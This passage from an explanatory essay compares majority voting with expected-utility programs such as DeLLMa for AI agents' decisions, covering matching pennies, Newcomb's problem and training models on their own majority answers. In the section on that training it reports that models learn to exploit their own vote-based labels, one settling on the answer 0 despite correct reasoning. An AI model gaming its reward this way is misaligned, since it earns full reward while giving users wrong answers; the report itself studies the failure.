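Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, go further and argue that cyclic choices can be justified. They point out that the paradox known from elections can arise within one person who compares the attributes of risky options. In one of their scenarios, described by Butler and Pogrebna, a broker chooses among portfolios with independent returns and earns a bonus only if the chosen portfolio outperforms the others over a year.

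| Portfolio | Possible returns | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| A | $4 million (probability 2/3) or $1 million (1/3) | $3 million |
| B | $3 million for certain | $3 million |
| C | $5 million (1/3) or $2 million (2/3) | $3 million |

A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3. But C beats A with probability 5/9, because C wins whenever it returns $5 million and also when it returns $2 million and A returns $1 million. A broker who relied on transitivity would infer from the first two comparisons that A is better than C and choose A, cutting the chance of a bonus from 5/9 to 4/9.

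The broker's choice also depends on which portfolios are available. When all three are available, A finishes first with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with 2/9, so the broker should choose A. If B is removed, the broker should switch to C. The laptop vote reversed in the same way, and for the broker the reversal makes sense.

This example is less of a challenge to expected utility theory than it first appears. The broker either gets the bonus or gets nothing, and is maximizing the bonus's expected value. Holding A against B is a different gamble from holding A against C, with a different chance of a bonus. If we describe the outcomes as getting or not getting the bonus, the broker's preferences no longer form a cycle. Butler and Blavatskyy's broader conclusion is more controversial, because it also covers people who choose outcomes for their own sake.

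People sometimes choose in cycles. Butler and Pogrebna designed 11 sets of three lotteries and asked people to choose between each pair, then repeated the test. In most sets, between a tenth and a third of the participants made cyclic choices. In one set, about 60% did so in each round, and about a third did so in both. But the most common cycle in that set ran opposite to the one that a preference for the most probable winner predicts. The result is some evidence that human preferences can be intransitive, but not that these people were choosing the most probable winner.

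The broker's incentives may also be bad for the investors. Suppose A's worse outcome changes from a gain of $1 million to a loss of $100 million. Every probability of winning stays the same, so the broker should still choose A when all three portfolios compete, even though A's expected return is now a loss of about $31 million. An AI agent that chooses by voting can put its user in the investors' position. The user has good reason to accept the most probable winner if only first place has value, as in a contest with a single prize.

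## Does calculating expected utility work better than voting?

A program that calculates expected utility beat voting by a wide margin in tests with GPT-4, but it lost that advantage in a later comparison with GPT-4o. These results rest on very few real outcomes. Voting is also defensible in theory when advisers are noisy and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

### How DeLLMa chooses an action

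The program is called DeLLMa, short for Decision-making Large Language Model assistant (Liu, Fu and colleagues, *DeLLMa*, 2025). The user supplies a goal, a list of actions and some background material, such as a report on the fruit market. The program then goes through four steps.

First, the model lists factors that could affect the goal, such as the climate or a crop's yield, with a few plausible values for each. A state assigns one value to each factor, so six factors with three values each give $3^6 = 729$ states.

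Second, the model rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program converts these words to numbers and scales them to add up to 1 for each factor. It treats the factors as independent, which makes states easy to sample but ignores connections such as the one between drought and low yields.

Third, the program estimates utilities. It samples some states, pairs each of them with every action, and has the model rank batches of these pairs. One pair might be planting apples in a continued drought, and another planting pears in a milder year. The program breaks each ranking into comparisons between two pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, which assumes that

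$$\Pr(i \text{ is preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the utility of pair $i$. A version called DeLLMa-Pairs uses every comparison in a ranking. DeLLMa-Top1 uses only the comparisons between the top-ranked pair and the others.

Finally, ordinary code averages each action's utility over the sampled states $S$ and returns the action with the highest average:

$$EU(a) \approx \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\theta \in S} U(\theta, a)$$

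All actions face the same sampled states, so none looks good merely because it drew favorable ones.

DeLLMa responds only partly to stakes because it derives its utilities from rankings. In the software update example, shipping a safe update ranks first, holding second and shipping a faulty update last, whether the faulty update would lose 100 or 100 million. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1, 0 and −1. With a credence of 0.7 that the update is safe, shipping scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and wins. It got the same score under a preference for the most probable winner, although its true expected utility was −23. The fitted utilities can reflect some differences in size if the model ranks similar outcomes inconsistently and very different ones consistently. But once the model always gives the same order, a larger loss doesn't change the utilities. A developer who knows the payoffs can avoid this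 problem by entering them in the code.

### The crop and stock tests

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on two kinds of decision. In the first, a California farmer chooses which fruit to plant. The background material comes from a US Department of Agriculture report of September 2021, and an action's utility is the fruit's price multiplied by its yield in the following year. In the second, an investor chooses one stock to buy on December 1, 2023 and sell at the end of the month, after seeing 24 months of prices. Each test has seven fruits or stocks and poses one problem for every set of two or more of them, for a total of 120 problems per test.

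The voting baseline took five samples at a temperature of 0.5, using a prompt that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that the samples often all agreed, even at much higher temperatures, so the vote usually differed little from a single answer.

The DeLLMa paper shows its comparison with voting only in charts, but *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures. Chen, Wang and colleagues took DeLLMa's GPT-4 scores from the DeLLMa paper and ran their own vote with three samples. The table shows how often each method picked the action that turned out best.

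| Model and method | Crops | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, vote | 27.5% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4, DeLLMa-Top1 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o, vote | 48.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, DeLLMa-Pairs | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o, DeLLMa-Top1 | 44.2% | 26.7% |

With GPT-4, DeLLMa-Pairs beat the vote by 42.5 percentage points on crops and 35.8 on stocks. The vote did slightly worse than random guessing, which would score about 30%. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the model echoing the sentiment of the background material. In one case, GPT-4's answer assumed that grapefruit prices would stay high because extreme weather had raised them the year before. DeLLMa made it account for other weather conditions.

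DeLLMa uses more prompt text than majority voting. For a choice among four fruits, voting used about 2,500 words of prompts and the largest version of DeLLMa used about 20,600. Voting could sample about 40 answers with that many words, but extra samples would hardly help if the answers already agree.

### Seven items and one outcome each

The 120 problems in each test are far from independent, because they all depend on a single ranking of seven fruits. The fruit that earned the most is the right answer in every problem that includes it, which is 63 of the 120. The runner-up is right in another 31, and one of the other five fruits is right in the remaining 26. A program that always picked the best fruit when it was available would score at least 52.5%. A single misjudgment about one fruit could therefore account for the whole gap between DeLLMa and the vote.

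The same structure helps explain odd results in Chen and colleagues' table. Voting with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, scored 56.7% on both tests, about twice GPT-4's score. The small model may have favored items that happened to do well that year.

Accuracy is also an odd way to grade an expected utility calculation, because it is a form of all-or-nothing utility, with full credit for the action that turns out best and none for a close second. If one fruit earns slightly more than another in most years but its whole crop fails in the rest, a program can raise its accuracy by choosing the riskier fruit. DeLLMa's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that it handled stakes better, only that it more often picked the action that turned out best.

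Liu and colleagues also report each method's utility as a share of the best available. On this measure, both full versions of DeLLMa beat the vote for every number of fruits. But the crop chart's scale runs only from 70% to 100%, which suggests that even the weakest method earned most of the possible revenue. The choice of measure makes the vote look much worse than it would if judged by its effect on the farmer's income.

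Another experiment casts doubt on how much the probabilities contributed. Liu and colleagues repeated the crop test with fewer samples and replaced the forecasts with equal probabilities for every value.

| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Equal probabilities | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, the difference is two problems out of 120. The forecasts were fairly accurate, with a calibration error of 0.06 for GPT-4's, compared with 0.33 for equal probabilities. So most of DeLLMa's advantage with GPT-4 probably came from making the model compare actions in specific situations, and little from weighting those situations by how likely they were.

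### Results with later models

With GPT-4o, voting averaged 37.9% over the two tests, against 35.4% for DeLLMa-Top1 and 30.8% for DeLLMa-Pairs. These differences are small, and Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but DeLLMa's large advantage did not carry over to the newer model.

DecisionFlow, the paper's own method, also scores actions explicitly. The model lists the attributes that matter for each action, weights them by importance, drops the minor ones and adds up the rest. With GPT-4o, DecisionFlow scored 76.7% on crops and 64.7% on stocks. It matched or beat majority voting with all five models tested, but the tests used the same seven fruits and seven stocks.

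Chen and colleagues' third test provides more independent evidence. In 200 medical triage scenarios, the model had to follow a value given in the prompt, such as strict adherence to protocol, or its opposite. GPT-4o's vote followed the value 89.0% of the time but its opposite only 49.5%. DecisionFlow's figures were 90.5% and 68.0%. Voting tends to return whatever the model would usually choose, which is a problem when the user wants something else. An explicit score makes it easier to change the goal of the decision, but human reviewers found that DecisionFlow made more mistakes in its scoring and filtering than in any other step.

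Neither paper tested majority voting with a reasoning model. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview one attempt at each problem, and it scored 33.3% on crops and 35.0% on stocks, compared with 73.3% and 64.2% for their best DeLLMa results with GPT-4. Reasoning models have improved considerably since then. The stock prices are also from December 2023, so the answers could be in the training data of newer models.

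A separate expected-utility calculation adds less if models already weigh probabilities and payoffs well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that models' choices in a task with financial gains and losses were approximately rational, given the chances of success they stated. This conflicts with the result of Wang, Zhou and colleagues described earlier, in which models kept answering questions no matter how large the penalty for mistakes.

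*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that the same action can fit different loss functions if the model's beliefs differ. For example, a model that declines a risky contract may assign it a low chance of success, or it may assign a high chance but weigh losses very heavily. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator has to measure the model's beliefs separately from its choices.

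### When a vote finds the best action

Suppose each sample tends to choose actions with higher expected utility but sometimes makes mistakes. Economists often describe such behavior with a formula called quantal response:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda\,EU(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda\,EU(b)}}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how rational the chooser is. At $\lambda = 0$ the chooser picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the chooser becomes almost certain to pick the best action.

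Under this formula, the action with the highest expected utility is always the most common answer, so a large vote will return it. In the software update example, shipping has an expected utility of −23 and holding has 0. With $\lambda = 0.05$, holding is the answer in 76% of single samples and 85% of three-sample majority votes. The stakes affect the vote here because they affect each sample, and counting removes some of the noise.

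Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, point out that the formula has the same form as sampling from a language model, with $\lambda$ in place of one divided by the temperature. The two match if the model's logits are proportional to expected utility. This is a strong assumption, because a model's logits also reflect which phrases are common and which answers its training rewarded, and neither necessarily corresponds to how good an action is.

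### The worst-case argument for majority voting

Huang, Xia and Kong also prove a result that does not need large votes. A program must choose between two options, such as buying or selling a stock, using the recommendations of $n$ advisers. The proof makes these assumptions:

- A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, so both mistakes are equally bad.
- Each adviser sees a separate piece of evidence. Given the true state, these pieces are independent and come from the same distribution.
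- Every adviser follows the quantal response formula with the same $\lambda$.
- The program sees only how many advisers chose each option. It does not know how likely each state is or how informative the evidence is.

A rule's regret is the difference between its expected utility and that of an ideal rule designed by someone who knows how the evidence relates to the truth. The theorem states that majority voting has the smallest possible worst-case regret whenever $\lambda$ is at or below a threshold that depends on $n$. With one or two advisers, this holds for every $\lambda$. With three, the threshold is about 2.6, and it falls as the group grows. At $\lambda = 2.6$, an adviser who is 70% sure that the stock will rise recommends buying 89% of the time.

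Noise favors the majority, as an example without noise helps show. Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise or fall. If it is going to rise, each of five perfectly rational advisers has a 40% chance of seeing proof that it will. An adviser who sees no proof thinks a fall is more likely and recommends selling. A single recommendation to buy therefore proves that the stock will rise, even if the other four advisers say sell. When the stock is going to rise, a program that buys on any such recommendation is right 92% of the time, while a majority vote is right only 32% of the time.

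This proof fails when advisers are noisy. At $\lambda = 2.6$, an adviser who has seen no evidence still recommends buying 21% of the time, so a single vote to buy may be a mistake. When advisers are this noisy and the program has no information about what evidence they have, following the majority is the safest policy.

Huang, Xia and Kong also prove that noise can improve a group's decisions. In their example, a stock has a 25% chance of rising, and an encouraging signal raises that to only 40%. Perfectly rational advisers always recommend selling, so their votes carry no information and the group is right 75% of the time. Noisy advisers with $\lambda = 2.5$ recommend buying 27% of the time after an encouraging signal and less than 1% of the time after a discouraging one. A majority of three such advisers is right 75.6% of the time.

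The improvement is tiny, and a program could get much more information from the advice by using how often advisers recommend buying in each case. About 27% of them recommend buying when the stock will rise and 14% when it will fall. With many advisers, a program that bought whenever more than 20% recommended it would almost always be right, while majority voting would almost always sell.

### Do language models fit the theorem?

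Huang, Xia and Kong tested GPT-4o mini at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. In one experiment, the model was given the color of a ball and asked which of two boxes it came from. They collected 20 answers to each of 400 versions of the problem. As the theory predicts, the model chose the likelier box more consistently at lower temperatures. The estimated $\lambda$ was 13.25 at a temperature of 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.

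In a second experiment, the model answered 500 multiple-choice math questions. In both experiments, single answers were slightly better at a temperature of 0, but votes over three or five samples were better at higher temperatures.

These results show that some randomness helps voting, as earlier studies of temperature found, but not that the theorem applies. Both estimates of $\lambda$ are far above the threshold of 2.6 for three votes, although majority voting can still be optimal above it. The more serious problem is that all the samples for a problem were based on the same ball, like Dietrich and List's jurors with shared evidence, while the theorem is about advisers with separate evidence.

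One of the math questions, about the ratio in which to mix two alloys, also shows the limits of adding noise. At temperature 0, 19 of 20 answers picked the same wrong option. At temperature 1, four of 20 picked the correct option and the other 16 picked the wrong one. Huang, Xia and Kong present this as a case where randomness helps. But a vote over five of those 20 answers would be right 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single answer.

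### The optimizer's curse

Calculating expected utility also has a weakness, because a program that picks the action with the highest estimated utility tends to pick one whose utility it has overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose a safe action is worth 10, and the program estimates its value correctly. Five risky actions are each worth 8, but the program estimates each at either 12 or 4, with equal probability and independently of the others. The program picks the safe action only if all five estimates are too low, which happens 1 time in 32. The other 31 times, it picks a risky action that it estimates at 12 but that is worth only 8.

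Voting can suffer from the same problem. If each sample makes its own noisy estimates and votes for the action with the highest one, the safe action gets about 3% of the votes and the rest go to risky actions. More samples won't raise the safe action's share. The quantal response formula avoids this result because it adds the same amount of noise to every action, whereas here only the risky actions have noisy estimates.

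Averaging works much better if the errors are independent. When the program averages the estimates from 25 samples before choosing, the chance that any risky action still looks better than the safe one falls to about 4%. Averaging can't remove an error that all the samples share, such as a model's tendency to overrate a certain kind of plan. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust estimates toward a typical value, and to adjust noisier estimates more.

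DeLLMa's results are consistent with this. A simpler version barely beat the baselines on stocks. It used only 50 samples in total and did not pair every action with the same states. Liu and colleagues think volatile prices made its estimates too noisy.

### Rules between voting and expected utility

Several rules use more information than a plain count without requiring a full model of states and utilities. One is to weight each vote by the model's confidence in it. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) has the model assess each of its solutions, turns the results into weights $\tilde{c}_i$, and returns

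$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\,\tilde{c}_i$$

Weighting the votes could improve accuracy a lot. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a nine-sample vote is right 73% of the time. If correct samples counted twice as much as wrong ones, that would rise to 94%. But the weights have to distinguish correct samples from wrong ones on the same question, and Althoubi found that none of seven confidence signals improved on a plain count. These weights also don't reflect the stakes.

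For panels of different models, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the weights that make the group's answer most likely to be right. If a model with accuracy $x$ chooses among $K$ answers, its weight in their Optimal Weight rule is

$$w = \log\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

On a question with four possible answers, a model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 3.30, and a model with 60% accuracy gets 1.50. One 90% model therefore outvotes two 60% models that agree with each other, by 3.30 to 3.01.

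The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the right answer. If so, the weights also give probabilities, because each answer's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its total weight. In this example, the better model's answer has a 55% chance of being right, and the answer of the other two has a 41% chance. The rule doesn't account for stakes, but a program could combine these probabilities with payoffs. Here, the program would not take an action that requires a 91% probability that the answer is right.

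Optimal Weight requires each model's accuracy, which normally has to be measured on questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues also propose Inverse Surprising Popularity, which uses only the patterns of agreement between models over many questions. It calculates the expected number of votes for each answer if the other models had answered differently, and picks the answer whose actual vote count exceeds this number by the most.

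In the paper's example, two models are always right and two guess at random between two options. If both guessers pick the wrong option, a plain vote is tied. The method chooses the accurate pair's answer because those two models have always agreed with each other, while each guesser has matched any other model only half the time. However, two copies of one bad model would also always agree. Without known answers, the method could not distinguish them from two accurate models, so, like voting, it depends on independent errors.

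Ai and colleagues tested these rules on panels of four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4. Their version of Optimal Weight estimated the models' accuracy from how much they agreed with each other, without using known answers.

| Test | Plain vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is better | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
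| MMLU, general knowledge | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Who will leave a maternal health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over voting were about 0.5 to 1.5 points, but larger on MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong answer. On those questions, the plain vote scored 17.2% and Optimal Weight scored 24.8%.

The last option is to have each sample score every action and then average the scores. If $U_i(a)$ is the score that sample $i$ gives to action $a$, the program returns

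$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} U_i(a)$$

This rule takes into account how good or bad each outcome would be, and it can choose a compromise that no sample ranks first. In the earlier doctor example, half of the samples would score drugs A, B and C at 100, 90 and 0, and the other half at 0, 90 and 100. Drug B wins with an average of 90, although it would get no votes.

Averaging works only if all the samples use the same scale. Rescaling each sample's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this when there are two actions, because it turns the average back into a vote. In the update example, a sample with an estimated gain of 10 from shipping and one with an estimated loss of 100 would both end up with a score of 1 for the higher-scoring action and 0 for the other. Shipping would then win by 0.7 to 0.3. Stating the units in the prompt is safer, as is taking only probabilities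 from the samples and applying the payoffs in code.

| Rule | What it needs besides the answers | Response to stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | Nothing | Only if the samples respond |
| Confidence-weighted vote | A confidence score for each sample | Only if the samples respond |
| Optimal Weight | Each model's accuracy | None, but its probabilities can be combined with payoffs |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | Many questions answered by the same models | None |
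| Threshold rule | Payoffs and error rates | Yes, through the number of votes required |
| DeLLMa | Factors, forecasts and rankings | Partial, because rankings hide the size of a loss |
| Averaged scores | A score for every action, on a common scale | Yes |
| Expected utility with payoffs in code | Probabilities from the model and payoffs from the developer | Yes |

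## Does the rule belong to the model or to the surrounding program?

The rule usually belongs to the whole system, because the same model can produce very different choices in different programs. Training can make the distinction less clear, since a model trained on its own majority answers starts to give the answers a vote would give, even when a program samples it only once.

### Three choosers built from the same weights

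Take the software update that gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is faulty. A model is asked how likely the update is to be safe and whether to ship it. Suppose every reply gives a probability of 0.7, but only 70% of the replies recommend shipping. Three programs could use these replies differently.

| Program | How it decides | Chance of shipping | Average expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
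| One sample | Follows the first recommendation | 70% | −16.1 |
| Vote | Follows the majority of 101 recommendations | Over 99.99% | −23 |
| Expected utility | Applies the payoffs to the stated probability | 0% | 0 |

If 0.7 is the right credence, as in the last column, the single sample does better than the vote because it holds the update 30% of the time. The third program, which is like a simple version of DeLLMa, always holds it.

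An evaluator who tested only one of these systems could be wrong about the other two. Suppose that when faulty updates cause a higher loss, the share of samples that recommend shipping falls from 90% to 60%. A system that takes one sample then ships much less often, but a vote over 1,001 samples still ships almost every time. If the share instead falls from 52% to 48%, the one-sample system's behavior hardly changes, while the vote goes from shipping 90% of the time to 10%.

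### How a small leaning becomes a fixed choice

If a model picks one of two options with probability $p$, the chance that this option wins a vote over an odd number $n$ of samples is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table gives this chance for three leanings.

| One sample | 11 votes | 101 votes | 1,001 votes | 10,001 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
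| 55% | 63% | 84% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 70% | 92% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A model that picks one option 55% of the time is close to undecided. A system that takes the majority of 1,001 sampled answers from that model picks the same option more than 999 times in 1,000. Someone who saw only the system's choices could easily mistake the model's slight leaning for a firm preference.

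### Matching pennies

This sharpening does harm when the best strategy is to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, where one player tries to match the other's choice, the safest strategy is to play heads and tails equally often. Suppose the winner of each round takes one dollar from the loser. If a player chooses heads with probability $p$ above one half, an opponent who always plays the best reply to heads wins with probability $p$ and gains an average of $2p-1$ dollars per round.

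| How a model with a 51% leaning plays | Chance of heads | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 51% | $0.02 |
| 101 votes | 58% | $0.16 |
| 1,001 votes | 74% | $0.47 |
| 10,001 votes | 98% | $0.95 |

An opponent can barely gain against a program that uses a single sample, but wins almost every round against one that takes a majority vote over the largest number of samples. Maximizing expected utility doesn't solve the problem, because a program that forecasts a 51% chance that its opponent will play heads will always play the best reply to heads, and an opponent who works this out can exploit it too.

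Current models are already predictable before anyone counts votes. *Do Language Models Mix?* used several versions of the game, including one in which the two actions are equally attractive. In that version, Gemma 4 with reasoning, as the matching player, picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. It chose each action 50% of the time overall only because each was listed first in half of the prompts. In every sampled reply to other versions, the model worked out the correct mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, it wrote that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one."

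Telling the models what mix to play did not help either. When the prompt gave two actions unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 with reasoning each chose the more probable one in all 3,840 of their replies. Their single samples already behave like a large vote, because they return the most probable option. Showing models their earlier choices made most of them alternate when the target was 50%, which is another pattern an opponent could learn.

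Giving models a random number generator largely fixed the problem when the prompt stated the probabilities. Across six models, the average gap between the target and the actual frequency fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game itself, models could decline to use the generator. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when one prize was larger than the others, and an opponent could still profit from four of the six models.

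Voting would distort the probabilities even if every sample used the random number generator correctly. In one version of the game, the second player should choose Left with probability 1/8. If each of 11 samples draws its own random number and follows this rule, Left wins the vote only about once in 1,000 games. With a base prize of $10, a player who mixes correctly earns $15 on average, but an opponent who expects Right every time can hold the voting player to about $10. The program should therefore decide on the probabilities first, then draw one random number to choose the action, without voting on the result.

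### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists often use Newcomb's problem, which Nozick first published in 1969, to distinguish causal from evidential decision theory, according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a very accurate predictor puts the million in box B if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

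Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction, so the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

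A majority vote returns whichever recommendation most samples give, without calculating expected utility under either evidential or causal decision theory. If 60% of samples recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, a vote over 101 independent samples will recommend it 98% of the time. The system may therefore seem to follow evidential decision theory consistently, even though 40% of its samples use causal reasoning. On another problem, the majority might go the other way, and the system would then follow a different theory.

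Voting also makes the agent more predictable. A predictor who knows the 60% share but cannot foresee the random draws can be right about a single sample at most 60% of the time. The same predictor is right about the vote 98% of the time. Newcomb's problem assumes a very accurate predictor, so it may fit the voting system but not a program that takes one sample.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues tested how models reason about such problems and found that models with a better understanding of the two theories also tended to favor the evidential answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in newer models, using the same questions. Agreement with evidential decision theory also rose with the effort setting, which controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. A developer can change that setting without changing the weights,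 so even the theory that one sample favors depends partly on the surrounding program.

The questions have since become part of a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its questions test understanding and have correct answers, and another 130 probe attitudes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answers 98% of the first group correctly. A model can therefore be almost always right about what each theory recommends, while a program that counts its votes applies neither theory.

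The two theories may not be the right categories for the model's reasoning. At maximum effort, Mythos 5 often brought up functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. This theory usually agrees with the evidential one on these questions. Anthropic found 12 transcripts in which the model concluded that the functional and evidential theories disagreed, and in 10 of them it chose the functional answer.

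The payoffs also affect some models' choices. In an informal test of seven models from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, all seven took one box. When the $1 million prize was reduced to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, switching is the right choice under evidential decision theory, because the expected value of taking one box is then about $991, compared with about $1,010 for taking two. Grok 4 calculated roughly the same values and still took one box. The test is too small to show how a vote over many samples would respond to the change.

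### A change that voting hides

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, which trained Kimi K2.6 on games between copies of itself, shows how much a majority vote can conceal. In these games, each copy earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 points and the other lost 1.

The training procedure sampled 16 attempts at a time and graded each by its average score against the others. If a share $c$ of its opponents cooperated, an attempt scored $c - (1-c) = 2c-1$ by cooperating and $2c$ by defecting. Defecting always scored one point more, so training reinforced it, even though a group that cooperated would have scored higher overall.

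The researchers then told the model about a survey in which most respondents took one box, and asked which of the two theories it agreed with more. It chose causal decision theory in 118 of 997 samples (12%) before training and in 253 of 998 (25%) afterward. A vote over 101 samples would almost certainly have returned the evidential answer both times (the chance of the causal answer was less than one in a million), so an evaluator who checked only the vote would have missed the change.

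For some models, voting does not change the answer to such questions. When the researchers openly asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each named functional decision theory all 100 times.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

Training can also move the vote from the program into the model's weights. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without supplied answers. The program samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. It then rewards the samples that gave this answer and adjusts the weights to make such samples more likely.

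If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, an answer that starts with a probability of 55% rises to 71% after one round, 83% after two and 98% after five. After two rounds, a single sample gives this answer about as often as a majority vote over 101 samples from the original model did. The deployed program no longer needs to count answers, so its code would contain no vote.

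*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability toward 1, whether or not it is correct. The model becomes more accurate if its most likely answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, a model that was right 45% of the time may end up almost never right. The proof assumes a simpler schedule than real training follows.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error from a second one, in which the sampled majority differs from the model's true mode. If a model gives one of two answers 55% of the time and ties are broken randomly, the less likely answer wins about 21% of 64-sample votes. Training then rewards that answer, and several such votes in a row could make it the new mode. Two training runs from the same nearly undecided model could therefore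 settle on opposite answers.

This kind of training creates a further problem for decisions. Suppose the model in the update example trains on its majority recommendation, and each round again doubles the odds. The share of samples that recommend shipping rises from 70% to 95% in three rounds. A program that used this share as a credence would now calculate an expected utility of about 4.4 for shipping, up from −23. It would ship the update even though the update hasn't changed and nobody has found new evidence that it is safe.

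*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that voting gives a useful training signal as long as the majority is more accurate than a single sample. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

In the clearest failure, a small model learned to give the same answer to different questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with rewards from majority votes. By step 846, the model's reasoning on a chemistry problem reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to a mechanics problem after deriving the right formula. The samples all agreed, so they all earned the full reward. Similarly, in *When Does Exploration Prevent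 Collapse?* (2026), a smaller model trained on ten-option questions mostly settled on one letter for all of them.

An ordinary vote cannot cause this kind of collapse, because counting answers doesn't change the model's answer distribution. Training does change it, and the next vote samples from the new distribution. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a wrong majority answer is rewarded, becomes more common and wins the next vote by more. It also finds that wrong majorities are much more frequent on harder benchmarks. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a set of competition problems, agreement among samples rose much faster with labels from votes than with true labels.

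The severity of these failures depends on how long training runs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that rewards based only on a model's own outputs eventually cause collapse, whatever the training settings. But majority voting was among the slowest of the tested methods to degrade, and it did not collapse within one pass through the data. By contrast, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards from majority votes can track those from verified answers, though it describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled. Developers can add outside checks, such as giving more weight to solutions that a tool has verified, so that the reward doesn't depend on agreement alone.

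### Does the program choose or only filter?

One could argue that the program only filters choices the model has already made. An ordinary vote over complete answers can return only an answer that some sample gave. All the reasoning comes from the model, and when the model nearly always gives the same answer, the vote returns what a single sample would usually have returned.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes a weakness of voting over finished answers. If most models in a group follow instructions that favor the same wrong answer, a minority may spot the error, but its reasoning can't change the vote. The proposed remedy changes the surrounding program so that the same models contribute to shared reasoning before they vote. This substantially improved accuracy when the majority was corrupted.

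The filter view is hard to apply to programs that do more than select from the model's choices. Voting on separate conditions can approve an action that every voter opposes, as the earlier example of the three employees showed. Voting at each step or averaging scores can also produce choices that no sample recommended.

Even when the program only selects among samples, the selection can change how the system behaves, giving it properties that no single sample has. In matching pennies, every move the system plays comes from some sample, but choosing the most common move makes a hard-to-exploit player easy to exploit. Likewise, each sample may rank its options consistently while the majority's preferences form a cycle.

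For a particular deployed system, the system view gives the better account of the rule. Saying that the system maximizes expected utility, or follows the majority, describes how its actions depend on its situation, and that depends on both the model and the program. A defender of the filter view could answer that the program is an arbitrary wrapper, while the model's dispositions carry over from one product to the next. This is a good reason to study those dispositions, and training on majority answers strengthens it, because the weights then encode the rule.

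### Testing a deployed system

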